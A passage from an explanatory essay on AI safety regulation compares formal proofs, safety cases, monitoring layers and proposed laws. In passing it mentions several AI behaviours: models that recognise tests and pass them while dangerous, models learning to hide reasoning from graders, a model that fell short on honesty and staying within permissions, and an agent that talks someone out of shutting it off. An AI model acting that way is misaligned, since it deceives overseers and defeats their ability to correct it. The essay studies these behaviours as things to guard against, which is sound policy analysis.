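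This calculation could justify almost any delay to a very powerful system, because nobody can measure a one-in-800,000 change in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A year's delay also helps only if somebody uses it to find or fix something. A more practical reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the records and decide whether to build the system. If outsiders had to prove that the system was dangerous, they might not have the evidence until after an accident.

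The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. It would require large developers to test their models and publish safety plans. To block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to go to a federal judge and show a danger that was both foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and threaten over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the evidence was unclear, the department would probably fail and the company could release the model.

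A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put the burden of proof on the developer. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, so unclear evidence would keep a model off the market. The two bills could require the same tests and still lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

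### The "only path" claim

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle of *Provably safe systems*, and they give several reasons for this claim.

One reason to require proof of safety comes from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful hostile AI may well find it.

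This is correct in principle for a finite machine with an exact specification, because checking every state would either prove the property or reveal a violation. But a proof may exist even if nobody can find it. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far too many to check.

There may also be a violation that nobody can find. Suppose a lock opens with a secret key of 128 bits. Someone could open it with a lucky guess, so nobody can prove that a stranger will never get in. But a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A faster method may exist, as with Rabin's encryption system, but people sensibly rely on such locks every day. The machines that Tegmark and Omohundro describe would rely on cryptographic keys too.

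Their argument about evidence is stronger. They write that an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, so people can fully trust only mathematical proof. A model that recognises tests can pass them and still be dangerous, but a sound checker will reject any false proof it produces. This is a good reason to prefer proofs when a system may be trying to deceive its examiners.

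People still need ordinary evidence that the specification and the world model are right, and an adversary can fake that evidence. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem. They point out that someone could hack a camera and alter its video, and they list provably reliable sensors among the things researchers still have to invent.

Tegmark and Omohundro also worry about people who ignore the rules. When Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, someone leaked its parameters within a week. A law that binds careful companies doesn't stop other people from running a stolen copy, so Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that won't run any program without a proof. This is a good argument for controlling the hardware, but a weaker one for requiring proofs. The hardware could instead require a regulator's digital signature, which the regulator could grant on the basis of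 tests, inspections or anything else it found convincing.

Finally, Tegmark and Omohundro say that people who favour other approaches "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". They owe the same explanation for their own approach, but can't yet give it for a general-purpose system because nobody knows how to specify harm. In the abstract, they call their approach the only path that guarantees safety, which is plausible if a guarantee means a mathematical proof. Later they argue that it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk, which is a much stronger claim because a plan without a guarantee can still succeed.

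### Assurance cases with mixed evidence

The weaker version of the requirement would demand strong evidence and let developers choose how to provide it. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety is an example. *Safety Cases*, an online guide that appears to summarise it, describes several kinds of argument a developer could make:

- inability: the system is not capable of causing the harm;
- control: people would notice harmful actions and correct them before they did damage;
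- incentives: the training process gave the system the goal its developers intended;
- understanding: people have analysed the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs.

Only the argument from understanding depends on deep transparency, and the guide says progress in interpretability could eventually make it possible. None of the four arguments requires a formal proof, although a proof about a safeguard, such as the rule that a doctor must approve every drug order, could strengthen the argument from control.

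The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities can stop working as models improve. When AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, was planning its research on safety cases, it considered capability tests sufficient because models then lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in that position needs a different argument. If none is strong enough, the developer must also stop under the weaker requirement.

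OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It accepts that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

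The documentation should cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set limits on this recognition that can block a run if exceeded. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since rewarding it could teach the model to hide things there. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

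卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's rules also require someone from another team to look for holes in the safety argument and write a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. These rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI.

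The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. The post also discusses OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model that fails its tests, but there is little evidence from it of what OpenAI would do if a model passed the tests and the rest of the safety case was weak.

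By November, OpenAI was using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and the layers fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. A safety case that relies on several layers therefore has to show how often they fail together, which is as hard to measure as it is for separately written versions of a program.

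A developer can also satisfy a rule that only requires a safety case by writing a bad one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and a regulator can check the structure more easily than it can decide whether the argument is defensible. The weaker requirement needs a minimum standard of evidence, or it could allow almost anything.

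### Cost and delay

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs are worth a great deal of money by comparing their cost with the size of the world economy, about $105 trillion in 2023, and asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Most people would pay, but the amount they would pay is not an estimate of what proofs would cost. Money also can't buy a specification of harm until somebody works out how to write one.

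Timing may be a bigger problem. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI might need to be an AGI before it could turn everything it has learned into readable code, which could be too late. They hope that a separate AI could do this earlier by examining the network. ARIA's experience suggests that proofs will be ready in time for well-defined software, but it provides little evidence about general-purpose assistants.

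Developers already know more about how much computing, time and staff weaker measures require. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, and that stricter security significantly delayed research. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It also plans to move more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These demands are substantial, but both companies have been able to meet them.

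Delay also leaves people without systems that would have helped them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrollable AI, replies that society can get almost all the benefits from AI built for specific problems. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This answer works well for protein research but is less convincing for a hospital that wants one assistant to help with whatever its staff need.

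### Less cautious developers

A developer that spends months collecting evidence loses ground to rivals that don't. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. This is a reason for a common requirement, since a rule that delays every company by six weeks would not change their relative positions.

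Voluntary commitments are less reliable than requirements. Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from them would be enough to endanger the public. If six companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their commitments for a year, the chance that all six do so is only 53%. In practice, if one company retreats from its commitments, the others will probably feel more pressure to follow.

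A national law doesn't bind developers in other countries. InfoCom reports that Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as well as Chinese remote access to data centres, so that American companies have enough of a lead to work more carefully.

The Future of Life Institute argues that an uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any enemy could, so being first would be worth very little. The argument is persuasive if losing control is nearly certain. But a government that puts the chance at 5% might decide to take the risk, especially if it expects a rival to take it anyway.

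This objection becomes more serious as the requirement gets stricter. A country with a two-year lead would still be ahead after a six-week delay, but if it demands a proof that nobody knows how to write, its rivals will eventually catch up. A strict requirement therefore depends much more on international agreement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Formal proofs would suit such an agreement because each country could check them for itself.

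### Certificates and false confidence

An official certificate could make people less careful. If it halved the chance of an accident each time someone used a system, but people then used the system three times as often, there would be 50% more accidents.

The people who write a safety case may also convince themselves that the system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking someone to argue for safety encourages them to look for reasons to believe in it. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before and missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

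The same discussion quotes Joshua Clymer, who studies safety cases, as saying that most of their value comes from making researchers think more clearly. Working on them drew his attention to problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, if a model turns hostile in one conversation in a million, 100,000 test conversations have a 90% chance of missing it, but with 100 million real conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

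OpenAI's dissent reports are a reasonable precaution against one-sided arguments, but reviewers from outside the company would be better. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they followed all the safety rules, so a certificate wouldn't protect them in court. Proofs leave less room for wishful thinking because a checker's result doesn't depend on what the developer hopes. But a regulator who saw only the word "proved" might not ask what the proof assumed.

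### What laws and companies demand now

The main national agreement in the United States is voluntary. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord fits on one page and that Trump called it "self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility that governments might later turn these steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

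California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Neither law requires a formal proof or an explanation of a model's internal calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces risks in models covered by these laws. Illinois SB 315 relies on audits, which can be no stricter than the standard the auditor applies.

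Companies' own safety policies also rely heavily on testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for stricter rules. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. In late November, Amodei proposed five rules for legislation, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a powerful new model to build its successor, though Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

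| Measure | Status | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and monitoring | The company, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Company guidelines | A written safety argument and a dissent report | Senior staff |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | Tests, safety plans and public reports | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce |
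| Amodei's five rules | Proposal | Risk assessments, tests, and safeguards that keep up with capabilities | Government agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Proposal | Whatever a new federal agency demands | The agency |
| Future of Life Institute's standards | Proposal | From nothing to a formal proof, depending on the system | National authorities |

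Only the Future of Life Institute explicitly demands a formal proof, and only for some systems. Its standards set requirements according to how many of three characteristics (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system has to a high degree. A system with none of them faces no requirements. A system with one needs a safety audit. For a system with two, the developer has to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. A system with all three counts as AGI, and the developer has to prove formally that it is controllable and will never resist being turned off. The standards also prohibit systems above certain limits on computing power until countries agree to raise those limits.

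These standards roughly match the burden to the danger, but counting an AI's characteristics can understate the danger it poses. An AI that designs viruses better than any expert, but does nothing else and acts only when asked, has just one of the characteristics, so it would need only an audit.

The leading AI agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks without supervision in many fields, often at an expert's level, so they would probably count as AGI. Engineers could prove that a switch cuts the power to an agent's computer whatever the agent does, just as they can for the lift's motor, but not that the agent would never talk somebody out of pressing it. The standards would therefore ban such agents for now. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, goes further and would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, even if the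 developer had a proof.

None of the proposals in the table specifically requires developers to explain how a model works inside. The closest is a separate proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. A developer could meet that standard if the model's written reasoning were readable, even without understanding the calculations that produced it.

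The measures differ more in how well outsiders could judge the evidence. The accord leaves a lot to the companies because it sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Amodei's evaluators would have much the same access as employees, so they could look for problems the company hadn't reported.

OpenAI's proposed thresholds would be harder for outsiders to check. They would rely mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, so nobody outside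 the company can verify them.
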